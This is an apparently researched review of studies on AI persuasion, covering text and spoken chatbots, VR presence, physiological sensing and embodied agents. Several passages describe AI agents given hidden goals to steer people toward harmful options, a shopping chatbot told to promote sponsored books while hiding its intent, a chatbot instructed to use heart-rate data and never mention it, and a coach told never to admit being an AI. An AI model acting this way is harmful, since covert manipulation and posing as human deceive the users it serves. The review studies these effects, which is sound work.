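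This matters for VR because speech is slow. At an ordinary pace, 294 words take about two minutes to say, and few customers would listen to a virtual shop assistant for that long without interrupting. Human persuaders would benefit from speaking, since most people talk several times faster than they type. A spoken agent might therefore have a much smaller advantage over people than models have in text. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an early test of spoken persuasion, in which conversations with the model shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person. That model is now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

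Conversation also seems to persuade people more than a single message does, at least in text. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. However, Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, found no such difference among 200 people who either read paragraphs in Hebrew or chatted on Telegram. Their study had only 50 people in each group and asked for yes-or-no answers, which miss small shifts in opinion. A second model also shortened the chatbot's messages, which may have removed some of the information that makes long chats persuasive.

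### A hidden goal is often enough

In the experiments described so far, the persuader argued openly for a position. A seller's agent might instead pose as a helpful adviser. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people, who considered imaginary decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three AI agents and rated them again. The first agent tried to help, the second had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

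In the financial scenarios, people shifted to a harmful option about 60% of the time with either manipulative agent and 36% of the time with the helpful one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were about 42% and 13%. The paper gives the helpful agent's financial result as 35.8% in the abstract but 28.3% in the results section, so the gap is either about 25 percentage points or a little over 30. The list of tactics brought no clear gain. Nobody lost any money, and people may be more careful with their own.

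*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a shopping experiment with more realistic stakes. The researchers let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a real book to receive, and randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Among people using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot told to promote them. Only 22.3% of people using the promotional chatbot reported noticing any bias. When the researchers also told it to hide its intent, the share choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, still well above the search page.

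Counting manipulative tactics doesn't reliably show how much influence an agent has. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers sometimes told the model to use particular manipulative tactics and sometimes gave it only a covert goal. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, and the results differed by country and between health, finance and public policy.

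### The dispute over personal data

The best-known evidence that a profile of the user makes a conversation more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 900 people each debated either GPT-4 or another person online for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with this data than against a human without it. Put another way, when these two opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

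That comparison changes both the debater and the data. GPT-4 without any data also did somewhat better than the human, by 21.9%, although this could have been chance. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data shows what the data add. The original paper reported a significant difference between the two, but it contained a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, put the gain in odds at 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all.

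Larger studies have found little gain from personalisation. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote 200-word political messages for individual readers. Messages based on the reader's real attributes shifted opinions by 4.83 points on average, messages based on false attributes by 3.12, and generic messages by 6.20. The difference between the accurate and generic messages was not statistically significant, and using nine attributes worked no better than using one. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of personalising whole conversations and found an average gain of 0.43 points, with no method gaining more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for customised messages over a generic one.

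Yet personalisation has sometimes worked. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political adverts matched to people's personalities were more effective than unmatched ones. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested short charity appeals in two experiments. Tailoring the appeals to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity made them more effective in one experiment, but the other found only that tailoring them to the wrong person made them less effective.

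Several things could reconcile these results. The range in Salvi and colleagues' correction is so wide that it includes a gain as small as the large studies found. People may also mostly respond to the same arguments, like the gym customers who all preferred one pitch, in which case knowing who they are helps little. Or a model may draw the wrong conclusions from a profile. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on an oversimplified picture of what, for example, Democrats believe. Personality might be a better guide than demographics, but better data can't fully explain the difference. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues also gave models each person's own explanation of their opinion, and the gain was still below one point.

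In a conversation, a model without a profile can still adapt to what the user says, so a profile adds only what the user hasn't revealed. How much the model can say may matter too. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to pick its arguments. A model that writes 300 words can include several arguments and let the reader find the convincing one. If this explanation is right, personal data would be more useful to an agent that speaks briefly, as most characters in VR do. Testing this would require varying both the length of the replies and the personal data the model receives.

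The evidence suggests that the gain from tailoring an argument to a person's profile is usually small compared with the effect of a good generic argument, but it does not show that personalisation cannot work. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) describe their null result as a lower bound, since they had tested one model with one style of prompt.

### A chatbot with access to heart rate and pupil size

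Rosenberg's feedback loop depends on reactions that change from one sentence to the next, unlike a fixed profile of age and politics. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, ran the closest test of that idea so far. Their 24 participants, recruited through a university, wore a VR headset with a heart-rate sensor and cameras that measure pupil size. Each person chose four topics they had a clear opinion on, from areas such as education, social media and the cost of living. They then had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes each with a chatbot that argued the opposite side.

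The chatbot was GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, and it could use at most two sentences per reply. It had no face or body, and the virtual surroundings were plain. In two of the four conversations, the software gave it data at every turn on how much the user's heart rate and pupil size had varied since the chatbot's last message appeared, along with the user's resting averages. The software also sent instructions to infer the user's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention these measurements. In the other two, the chatbot received neither the data nor these instructions.

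Participants first had two conversations with the chatbot, one with sensing on and one with it off, and did not know about the sensing. The researchers then told them that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupils, and the participants had two more conversations, one of each kind. The order within each pair varied. After every conversation, participants rated how persuasive the chatbot had been and gave their opinion on the topic again.

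| Measure | Sensing off | Sensing on |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived persuasiveness before disclosure, from 1 to 7 | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Opinion moved toward the chatbot's | 12 of 46 conversations | 25 of 47 conversations |
| Opinion moved away from the chatbot's | 6 of 46 | 6 of 47 |
| Opinion did not change | 28 of 46 | 16 of 47 |
| Chatbot replies containing a question mark | 91.9% | 67.9% |

With sensing on, opinions moved an average of 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale. The chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more statements, and the conversations were slightly shorter. The opinion figures cover conversations before and after disclosure, but exclude three in which the person started from a neutral position.

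After disclosure, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive overall, and the advantage from sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which could have been chance. There was no clear drop in how much their opinions changed. Learning about the sensing may have made people more critical of the chatbot without making them harder to sway. That would fit with other work in text, where a "Sponsored" label barely reduced the book chatbot's success, and *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found much the same for warnings about targeted political adverts. But disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot could also explain the lower ratings. The experiment also had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real drop in opinion change.

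Knowing about the sensing did not help participants notice it at work. One told the researchers, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

### How far to trust the result

The effect on opinions is surprisingly large. An effect of 0.57 points on a seven-point scale equals about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, over 20 times the average gain from personalisation in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the scales and settings differ, but the size of the gap is a reason for caution. Small experiments that find a statistically significant effect tend to overestimate its size, because with few participants only a large difference reaches significance. The confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, or about 1 to 18 points on the 0 to 100 scale, so the true effect could be small.

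The conditions may also have favoured sensing. The chatbot was held to a two-sentence limit and couldn't provide the volume of information that makes current models so persuasive in text, so tone may have mattered more. A newer model might use the signals better, or it might persuade so well without them that they add little. The chatbot also had no body, so the experiment doesn't show what an embodied agent could do by changing its expression or posture as well.

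The biggest problem is that, with sensing on, the chatbot received both the data and an instruction to infer the user's state and adapt to it. The instruction alone might have made it more assertive or more sympathetic. The drop in questions shows that its style did change.

In a preliminary test, Wei and colleagues had varied the data and the instruction separately, but only to see how they affected the chatbot's wording. Four researchers judged whether its replies showed signs of adapting to emotion. They saw such signs in 99.6% of judgements when the chatbot had both data and instruction, 15.1% with the instruction alone, 2.8% with the data alone and 7.1% with neither. So the chatbot needed both to change its replies visibly. This doesn't show that it identified anyone's emotions correctly. A model given numbers and an instruction to interpret them may write in an emotional tone even if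 the numbers are meaningless, and heart rate and pupil size are ambiguous signs of emotion at best.

### What false signals would show

A control with false signals could settle much of this. Some participants would talk to a chatbot that received their own live data, while others would talk to the same chatbot but with data recorded from somebody else. The chatbot would have the same access to numbers, the same instructions and the same incentive to sound perceptive in both groups, so only the accuracy of the signals would differ.

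The experiment would also need a group with no signals and no instruction to adapt. Otherwise a harmful misreading could make an accurate reading look useful. Hackenburg and Margetts's political messages illustrate the danger, since the accurately targeted ones scored higher than the falsely targeted ones but lower than the generic ones. The main possible results would mean different things:

| Result | Interpretation |
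|---|---|
| Real and false signals work equally well, and both beat no signals | The instruction or the mere presence of numbers changes the chatbot's style, and reading the user adds nothing |
| Real signals beat both false signals and no signals | Accurate sensing makes the chatbot more persuasive |
| Real signals and no signals work equally well, and both beat false signals | Misreading people does harm, but reading them correctly brings no gain |
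| All three work equally well | Neither the signals nor the instruction matters much |

Such an experiment would need far more than 24 people. If 24 people each tried both versions, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if it were at least about 0.6 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much the difference between the two versions varies from person to person. The benefit of accurate signals over false ones might well be smaller than that. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with the same reliability would take about 200 people.

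## Whether a feeling of presence makes a message more persuasive

Everyone who argued with Wei and colleagues' heart-rate chatbot wore a VR headset, so the experiment can't show whether the headset itself made the chatbot more persuasive. Charities and advertisers who pay for VR campaigns assume that more immersive equipment gives people a stronger sense of presence, and that people who feel present are easier to persuade. Researchers have good evidence for the first assumption but much weaker evidence for the second.

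### How presence might persuade

A charity might film a remote beach covered in plastic waste and show the film in a headset. The headset supplies more sensory detail than a leaflet, which may make the visit feel like first-hand experience, and people tend to trust that more than a report. The scene may also provoke stronger emotions, such as guilt or affection for the seals on the beach. And it may reduce psychological distance, the sense that something is remote in space, in time or from one's own life. This distance is a problem for charities because it makes a faraway beach easy to ignore.

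Another possible explanation is absorption in the story, which psychologists call narrative transportation. It differs from presence, since a reader can be absorbed in a novel without feeling physically present in its setting. Absorbed viewers have less attention to spare for objections and may not want to interrupt the story to look for them. The film might persuade them partly because they think of fewer objections.

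*Persuasive communication and spatial presence* (Breves, 2023) reviews 108 empirical articles and combines these ideas into a four-step model. In this model, presence first creates an illusion of direct experience. That illusion changes the viewer's emotions, involvement and view of the message's credibility. The viewer then has more thoughts that agree with the message and fewer that oppose it, and finally the viewer's attitudes and intentions shift. Nausea and mental overload can disrupt the process.

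The model brings order to the field's varied explanations. In *How good is “VR for Good”?*, a doctoral thesis on VR for social causes, Nikolaou (2022) complains that explanations differ from study to study, even among studies that find an effect.

### Shortcuts and careful thought

The third step of the model draws on a theory that the psychologist Shelly Chaiken published in 1980. People can judge a message systematically, by examining its evidence, or heuristically, by relying on a shortcut such as "experts are usually right". They can also do both, in which case the shortcut may form a first impression that influences the careful thinking that follows.

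People in VR might use the mental shortcut "if something looks real, it must be good". A customer who walks around a solid-looking virtual kitchen may give the seller's claims about its durability too much credit. If the customer then thinks hard about those claims, they may mostly come up with reasons to believe them. Presence could therefore influence people who take a decision seriously as well as those who barely think about it.

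Shin and Lee (2024), in *Harnessing 360‐Degree Video to Prompt Users to Think Along With Pro‐Environmental Campaign*, tested Breves's model on 60 people, who watched a campaign film in a headset or on a flat screen. The headset increased presence. People who felt little presence found the message less credible, and those who found it more credible generally had more thoughts that agreed with it. But these thoughts were only weakly and inconsistently related to plans to act. The researchers assigned only the viewing format, so the other links are correlations.

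Other experiments have found the opposite. Shin and Lee describe one in which adding a 360-degree view to photographs lowered the credibility of a message, and another in which presence reduced people's engagement with environmental issues. They suspect that a movable view of a still photograph feels unnatural, which might explain the first result.

### A virtual repeat of Milgram's experiment

A repeat of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments provides striking evidence that people respond to events they know are unreal. In the 1960s, Milgram told participants to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In one version, 65% of participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite his protests.

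Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, replaced the actor who played Milgram's Learner with a virtual woman. Their 34 participants sat next to a real experimenter in a room with stereo images projected on three walls and the floor. All knew that the Learner was a computer character. For 23 of them, she was visible behind a window, cried out at the shocks and demanded to stop. The other 11 saw her only briefly at the start, and she then answered by text and never protested.

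Six of the 23 people who could see her stopped before the last shock, while none of the 11 in the text group did. Asked afterwards, 12 of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one person in the text group. People had rarely withdrawn from the laboratory's earlier VR studies. Only about five of the hundreds who took part had done so, all because of motion sickness.

People who could see the Learner showed the clearest sign of concern near the end, when she stopped answering. The rules counted silence as a mistake that required a shock, but these participants waited a median of 23 seconds before saying "Incorrect", compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of them read the question to her again, which nobody in the text group did. The average heart rate of those who could see her rose from 70 beats per minute at rest to 78 by the end.

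Participants showed similar concern in a later version with a male Learner and 40 male students. Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, found that the students tried to help the Learner by reading the correct answer more loudly than the wrong ones. The correct answers were in capital letters, which might have made people read them louder anyway, so the researchers compared the recordings with those of 20 men who read the same words with no Learner present. Six of the 40 students asked to quit. The researchers also note that people reacted less intensely and obeyed more in the earlier virtual version than in Milgram's original.

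Neither experiment isolates the effect of immersion. In the 2006 experiment, both groups sat in the same projection room, and the text group's Learner was invisible and also didn't protest about the shocks. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what effect written protests would have had. No one watched her protest on an ordinary monitor, where she might also have made people hesitate.

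The result is even weaker as evidence about persuasion. The virtual woman pleaded with people to stop, but 17 of the 23 gave her every shock. They had a good reason to continue because they knew nobody was being hurt, but that can't be the whole explanation, since most people in Milgram's version continued without knowing this. The experiment shows that a virtual character can make people hesitate, worry and sweat without getting them to do what it asks.

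### What the pooled studies found

Researchers have combined the results of many experiments in meta-analyses. These usually express an effect in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

*How immersive is enough?* (Cummings and Bailenson, 2016) is the main source on the link between equipment and presence. It found that body tracking, stereo images and a wide field of view increased presence more than most other improvements, including better pictures and sound. A cartoonish world that responds properly to movement can therefore feel more like a place than a beautiful one that doesn't.

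*Present, empathetic, and persuaded* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares stories in more and less immersive media. *Changing social attitudes with Virtual Reality* (Boomgaarden, Nikolaou and Schwabe, 2022) covers attitudes to social issues and groups of people. The largest of these reviews, *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality*, covers empathy, attitudes and helpful behaviour towards people who face discrimination or exclusion.

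| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Result for more immersive versions |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Bailenson | 115 effects from 83 studies | Medium effect on presence |
| Ma and colleagues | 25 sets of results | Strong effect on presence, small effects on persuasion and empathy |
| Boomgaarden and colleagues | 50 findings from 39 studies | Significantly more change in social attitudes |
| *Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality* | 85 studies | Small to moderate effect on empathy, attitudes and behaviour |

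Immersive versions of a message seem to persuade a little better on average. Nikolaou, whose thesis includes the review of social attitudes, calls the effect modest. But the reviews are not independent, because the largest updates six earlier meta-analyses, so some of the same experiments are probably counted more than once. That review found that VR increased people's emotional response to others more than their understanding of them.

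Most of this research concerns sympathetic causes. A vivid scene can readily evoke the compassion that a film about refugees depends on, but someone choosing a mortgage mainly needs to compare terms, so the averages may not apply to a virtual mortgage adviser.

### The same campaign in four media

In an experiment at the University of Cologne, presence rose without much change in what people planned to do. Zimmermann, Wolf and Kaspar (2025), in *Virtual reality versus classic presentations of mass media campaigns*, used three short Greenpeace documentaries about plastic in the Hebrides, melting Arctic ice and dams in the Amazon. They presented the documentaries to four groups of 32 people, as 360-degree films in a headset, flat films on a television, soundtracks or printed transcripts.

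| Average response | VR | Flat video | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence, from 1 to 5 | 3.62 | 2.72 | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Absorption in the story, from 1 to 7 | 4.98 | 4.54 | 4.50 | 4.35 |
| Intention to help protect the area, from 1 to 7 | 5.22 | 4.89 | 4.68 | 4.82 |
| Willingness to donate, from 1 to 7 | 5.18 | 4.80 | 4.86 | 4.64 |
| Donation to Greenpeace that seemed justified | €50.47 | €45.74 | €43.92 | €50.41 |

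The headset clearly increased presence, but the medium had no significant overall effect on people's intentions or on how large a donation to Greenpeace they thought was justified. The amount was almost exactly the same for people who read a plain transcript as for those who looked around the Arctic in a headset.

Zimmermann and colleagues found an indirect effect of immersion on people's intention to protect the environment through absorption in the story, but not through presence. They treated text, audio, flat video and VR as four equal steps in immersion. Each step was associated with 0.19 points more absorption, and each point of absorption with about 0.52 points more intention. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of roughly 0.10 points per step, or 0.30 points between text and VR.

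The indirect effect is suggestive at best, because random assignment supports the first number but not the second. Someone who already cared about the Arctic would probably be both more absorbed and more willing to help. The team did not measure people's attitudes beforehand, fearing that the questions would influence later answers. It also recruited mainly young academics, a group already worried about the climate, which left less room for a film to change their minds.

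The lack of an overall effect is just as easy to overinterpret. With 32 people per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Intention to protect the environment was about a third of a standard deviation higher with VR than with flat video. A benefit of that size would matter to a charity, but an experiment this small would usually miss it.

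### How a strong effect becomes a weak one

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why a large effect on presence can leave a small effect on persuasion. Suppose a headset raises presence by 0.8 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of presence moves attitudes by 0.2 standard deviations towards the message. The headset then moves attitudes by

$$0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$$

standard deviations. If it also distracts people from the message, at a cost of 0.10, only 0.06 remains.

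An experiment needs about 25 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect on presence. To have the same chance of detecting an effect on attitudes, it would need about 610 per group if the effect is 0.16, and over 4,000 if it is 0.06. A typical laboratory study will therefore find that VR increases presence, but its result on persuasion will depend largely on chance. This could explain much of the disagreement between studies, even if the true effect were the same in all of them.

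The link between presence and persuasion may be weak because feeling present in a place doesn't determine what someone thinks about it. A convincing virtual tour of an oil rig could impress some visitors with the engineering and make others dislike drilling even more. In the Cologne study, presence did not differ reliably between text, audio and flat video, perhaps because readers and listeners pictured the scenes for themselves.

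VR may also distract people from the message. In one experiment that Zimmermann and colleagues summarise, people liked a VR experience more than a 360-degree video on a flat screen but remembered less of it. In another, VR increased presence but people learned less. Distraction makes a good argument less persuasive if viewers miss part of it, but it might make a bad argument more persuasive, because viewers have less attention left for finding its faults.

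### The trouble with the comparisons

Many participants have hardly ever used VR, and their enjoyment of the headset may improve their opinion of the message. Zimmermann and colleagues think novelty may explain why their VR group reported more positive feelings. If so, part of the benefit would fade as people got used to headsets.

One way to control for the effect of wearing a headset is to give everyone one. Nelson and colleagues did this in 2020 with environmental films, and the 360-degree version raised more donations than a flat version shown in the same kind of headset. Wearing a headset can't explain that difference, but the novelty of being able to look around might.

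Whether VR appears to work can even depend on what it is compared with. Gürerk and Kasulke found that a 360-degree film about refugees, seen in a headset, attracted more donors and larger gifts than a written appeal, but did no better than the same film on a flat screen where viewers could move the camera. Someone who saw only the first comparison might attribute to presence an effect that any interactive film could have had.

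Self-reports are also a difficulty, because people who say they plan to give money may not give it. Walewijns and colleagues found that VR increased people's intention to donate but not their actual donations. Kristofferson and colleagues did find an increase in real donations, but presence did not account for it. Researchers also often question participants straight after the experience, as the Cologne team did after each film of about three and a half minutes, so their studies can't show whether a change lasts.

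A better test would keep the headset, the film and the message the same and vary only the features that affect presence most. Some viewers would get a wide stereo view, and others a narrower one without depth. Important events would have to stay near the centre of the view so that nobody missed part of the message. If presence itself makes a message more persuasive, the viewers with the wide stereo view should change their minds more. The test would also need hundreds of people, for the reasons above.

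### Handing a decision to a virtual agent

Few of these studies involve a character that offers to do something for the user. *Delegation to Virtual Agents in Critical Scenarios* (Sun, 2023) describes two experiments on whether immersion makes people more willing to let an embodied agent decide for them. Both experiments measured choices rather than intentions and used the same kind of agent on each device.

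In the first experiment, 30 people played a strategy game in which they divided ten litres of drink concentrate between cities and tried to supply more than a rival. They played on a laptop, a HoloLens 2 AR headset and a Quest 2 VR headset, in varying order. After three practice rounds against an agent, they could let that agent play the next three for them. They believed that their pay depended on those rounds, although everyone received the same amount. Four people delegated on the laptop and seven on each headset, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the agent almost equally trustworthy on all three devices.

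In the second experiment, 30 other people imagined that they managed an investment fund and had to predict whether 15 share prices would rise or fall. For each share, they could leave the prediction to a friendly robot, which had first introduced itself and answered questions from a menu. People using a Quest 2 headset reported more rapport with the robot than people using a laptop, which was the only significant difference among six questionnaire measures. But the two groups delegated about as often, with averages of 4.2 times for the headset group and 4.1 for the laptop group.

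People may delegate tasks to virtual assistants even without a headset. *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices* (Yang, Palma and Drichoutis, 2023) reports two online experiments in which participants generally delegated a search to virtual assistants more often than to humans.

Sun concludes that performance influences delegation more than immersion does, and advises developers to focus on making agents good at their task. The advice is sensible, but these two experiments can't rule out a useful effect of immersion. With 15 people per group, the share-price experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, far larger than the effects on persuasion in the meta-analyses. Sun also hid the robot's results, so participants never learned whether its predictions were any good. Most participants made most of the decisions themselves.

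## Whether an agent with a body persuades better than text

The investors in Sun's experiment dealt with the same robot on a laptop and in a headset, so the experiment compared devices, not agents. Developers also have to decide whether an agent needs a body. A language model can present its arguments as text or speak them through a character seated across the table. The character takes more work to build and delivers information more slowly, so its face and voice have to add something just to match plain text.

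### Why a face might matter

People often apply social rules to computers, for example by thanking a voice assistant. B. J. Fogg, an early researcher of persuasive technology, argued that such responses are automatic when a machine gives social cues, such as signs of emotion, a personality or a familiar role. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) explains that these cues let a machine use ordinary tools of social influence, including praise and returned favours. A text chatbot can already give some of these cues, for example by flattering a customer or acting as an adviser. A body also provides facial expressions, posture and eye contact, which may or may not add much to the effect of the words.

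Two theories differ on when people respond socially to a character. In the threshold model, proposed by the psychologist Jim Blascovich and colleagues, the response depends on how realistically the character behaves and on whether users believe a person or software controls it (perceived agency). Even crude behaviour is enough if users believe a person is in control, but a character they believe is controlled by software has to behave much more like a human to have the same influence. According to the media equation, people respond to social cues in the same way whoever they think is behind them.

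Suppose a virtual shop assistant recommends a coat while standing stiffly. The threshold model predicts that the recommendation will have social influence on a customer who thinks an employee is speaking through the character, but little on one who thinks it is software. If the assistant starts to nod and gesture, the second customer should begin to respond too. Lifelike animation should therefore matter most for characters that users know to be AI. The media equation instead predicts that the two customers will react alike whether or not the assistant moves.

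### Whether it matters who seems to be in control

Researchers usually test these theories by telling some participants that a person controls a character and others that a computer does. *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) summarises Fox and colleagues' meta-analysis of such experiments. Characters had more social influence when participants believed that a person was in control. The difference was larger in competitive and cooperative tasks than in neutral ones. It was also larger when a person actually controlled the character in both groups, perhaps because participants find it hard to believe that a person controls a scripted character.

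A later meta-analysis by Felnhofer, Knaust and Weiss covers only immersive VR, across 20 studies and 911 people. Believing that a person controlled the character raised social presence by 0.65 standard deviations and improved people's opinion of the character by 0.30, but had no detectable effect on their behaviour. This seems to conflict with the desktop studies in Fox and colleagues' review, where the belief affected objective measures more than people's ratings. The immersive studies averaged only about 46 people each and often recorded automatic behaviour, such as where people looked. Neither review shows whether people accept an argument more readily from a character they believe to be human.

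In another experiment, which Zhang and colleagues also describe, von der Pütten and colleagues varied how realistically a character behaved and who participants were told controlled it. They found that realistic behaviour changed both how people judged the character and how they responded to it, while the claim about who controlled it changed neither. That fits the media equation better than the threshold model. Seeming like software can also help. In one study, people were willing to tell a virtual interviewer more about themselves when they thought a computer controlled it.

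People also seem to keep their initial beliefs about who controls a character. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, 24 people in VR interviewed four virtual women, asking each the same five questions. Before each interview, the researchers truthfully told participants whether a person or a computer would control the character at the start. In two of the four interviews, control switched without notice after the second answer. Participants later watched recordings, knowing that control might have switched, and moved a slider to show who they thought was in control at each moment. The researchers found no evidence that the switches changed these judgements, which mostly followed what participants had been told at the start. Yet participants liked the characters more when a person controlled them for longer or later in the interview, so they seem to have reacted to the difference without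 recognising it.

The switch was unusually hard to spot, because the "computer" played recordings of the same researcher who controlled the characters live. People might notice a switch to a language model sooner. If the result also holds for language models, a company could have a human salesperson start a conversation and then hand it over to software, and the customer might still believe they were talking to a person.

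In text, believing that a chatbot is human seems to make it little more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compares chatbots that called themselves human with chatbots that called themselves AI. The difference in persuasion was 0.00 points on the study's scale straight after the conversation and 0.018 points five weeks later, both well within the margin of error. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise note that research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. A good argument contains the same information whoever sends it, which may be why the label matters less for persuasion than for liking or social presence.

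### Older evidence on adding a face

In 2007, Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen combined 25 studies and found that adding a face to an interface explained only about 2.5% of the variation in results, equivalent to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. The effects were larger on people's answers in questionnaires and interviews than on behaviour such as task performance and memory. Adding a face also made more difference than animating it more realistically. This fits poorly with the threshold model, which predicts that realism matters more when people know they are dealing with software, as users of these interfaces mostly would have.

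The characters in those studies couldn't hold an open conversation, so their faces could add little. Language models have made such conversation possible, and two recent experiments have compared talking characters with text chatbots.

### A health coach and a snack

Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024), in *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, built health coaches with GPT-4. Forty people put on a headset and talked aloud with a coach that sat in a virtual living room, followed them with its eyes and moved its lips roughly in time with its speech. Another 20 typed to a text chatbot with the same instructions, including to act like a human and never admit to being an AI. Everyone had a five-minute chat to get acquainted, then a five-minute consultation about food and exercise. Afterwards the researchers offered snacks, supposedly as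 a thank-you, and recorded who took nuts or fruit snacks and who took biscuits.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Coach in VR | Text chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of being in the place | 3.57 | 2.35 |
| Feeling of being there with the coach | 3.49 | 2.58 |
| Social presence | 3.16 | 2.81 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the smallest was in social presence, where one might expect a body to help most. The headset alone could explain much of the gain in the feeling of place. The coaches also had cartoonish faces, made few gestures and took seconds to reply, any of which could have reduced social presence.

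The snacks are the most interesting measure because they were a real choice. However, the paper analyses them only among the VR users, to test whether a coach of the user's own gender was more persuasive. It reports no comparison of snack choices between VR and text, so its evidence for the benefits of embodiment is limited to presence. Even with that comparison, groups of 40 and 20 could reliably reveal only a huge difference, such as 85% choosing a healthy snack in one group and 50% in the other.

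Lim and colleagues expected a matching gender to help, partly because Guadagno and colleagues had found in 2007 that people changed their attitudes to a campus security policy more after meeting a virtual character of their own gender. Judging from the paper's regression figures, 14 of the 18 people in the snack experiment who had a coach of the other gender chose a healthy snack, compared with 9 of the 19 who had a coach of their own gender. (The analysis left out three nonbinary participants.) The difference was borderline (p = 0.048 in one test and 0.064 in another), and the researchers did not treat it as significant. Matching gender made no difference to how much people liked the coach either.

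### Four characters and a chatbot

The second experiment was much larger and did compare how characters and text affected a choice. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups of about 95. Four groups talked aloud about sustainable shopping with an AI character on a screen. The characters were a beluga whale, likenesses of the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman with no special expertise. The fifth group typed to a chatbot that also had no special expertise, and the sixth had no conversation. The characters had synthetic voices, but their pictures were still.

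Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two products in each of four categories: fruit, snacks, shampoo and soap. The products in each pair cost the same, but one had less packaging. Each person's score, from 0 to 4, was the number of times they picked the product with less packaging. The table shows how much scores rose during the first session, then compares the groups after adjusting for starting scores and personal characteristics. The last column comes from a follow-up about two months later.

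| Group | Rise in score | Compared with no conversation | Compared with text chatbot | Compared with no conversation, two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 1.00 | +0.49 | +0.51 | +0.66 |
| Greta Thunberg | 1.07 | +0.61 | +0.60 | +0.45 |
| Emma Watson | 0.89 | +0.48 | +0.50 | +0.29 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.94 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.26 |
| Text chatbot | 0.62 | 0.00 | – | −0.05 |
| No conversation | 0.57 | – | – | – |

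In the first session, people chose products with less packaging more often after talking to any of the four characters than after using the text chatbot or having no conversation. The differences between the characters were small enough to be chance. The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the chatbot, because both had a neutral identity, similar instructions and the same facts. Out of four choices, people picked the product with less packaging an average of 0.40 more times after talking to the woman than after using the chatbot, a difference of about 10 percentage points.

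Credibility doesn't seem to explain this. People gave the unnamed woman and the chatbot the same average rating, 4.69 out of 7, for attractiveness, trustworthiness and expertise combined. Speaking aloud might instead have made the advice about packaging easier to remember, or made people feel more obliged to follow it a few minutes later.

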